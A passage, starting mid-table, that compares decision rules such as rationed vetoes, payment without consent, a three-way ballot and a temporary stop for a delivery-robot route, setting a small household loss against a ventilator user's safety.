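| Rationed vetoes over twenty schedules | Household can exclude its worst schedule | Resident can exclude one schedule, but the others use the same charger |
| Payment without consent | Route runs, and the household receives its assessed loss | Route runs, and money can't undo a death |
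| Temporary stop | Route pauses and probably resumes | Route pauses until a reviewer decides |

For the small harm, payment without consent works best. If the official assesses the loss correctly, the company pays 3, keeps 72, and leaves nobody worse off. If the official assesses it at 2, the household is only 1 short. The three-way ballot gives this household more power than it needs, because nothing discourages it from using the veto when an ordinary "no" would fail. Rationed vetoes are useful if the household minds one particular hour and the company can easily deliver at another.

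A threshold of nine out of ten is dangerous in the ventilator case because it lets the group override the resident's household. The three-way ballot lets the resident stop the route alone, if somebody has explained the risk before the vote. A temporary stop can also prevent the death if the company has to announce the charger before switching it on and the route stays closed while the reviewer is unsure. The reviewer might then require a separate power supply for the charger, which would let the robot run without endangering the resident.
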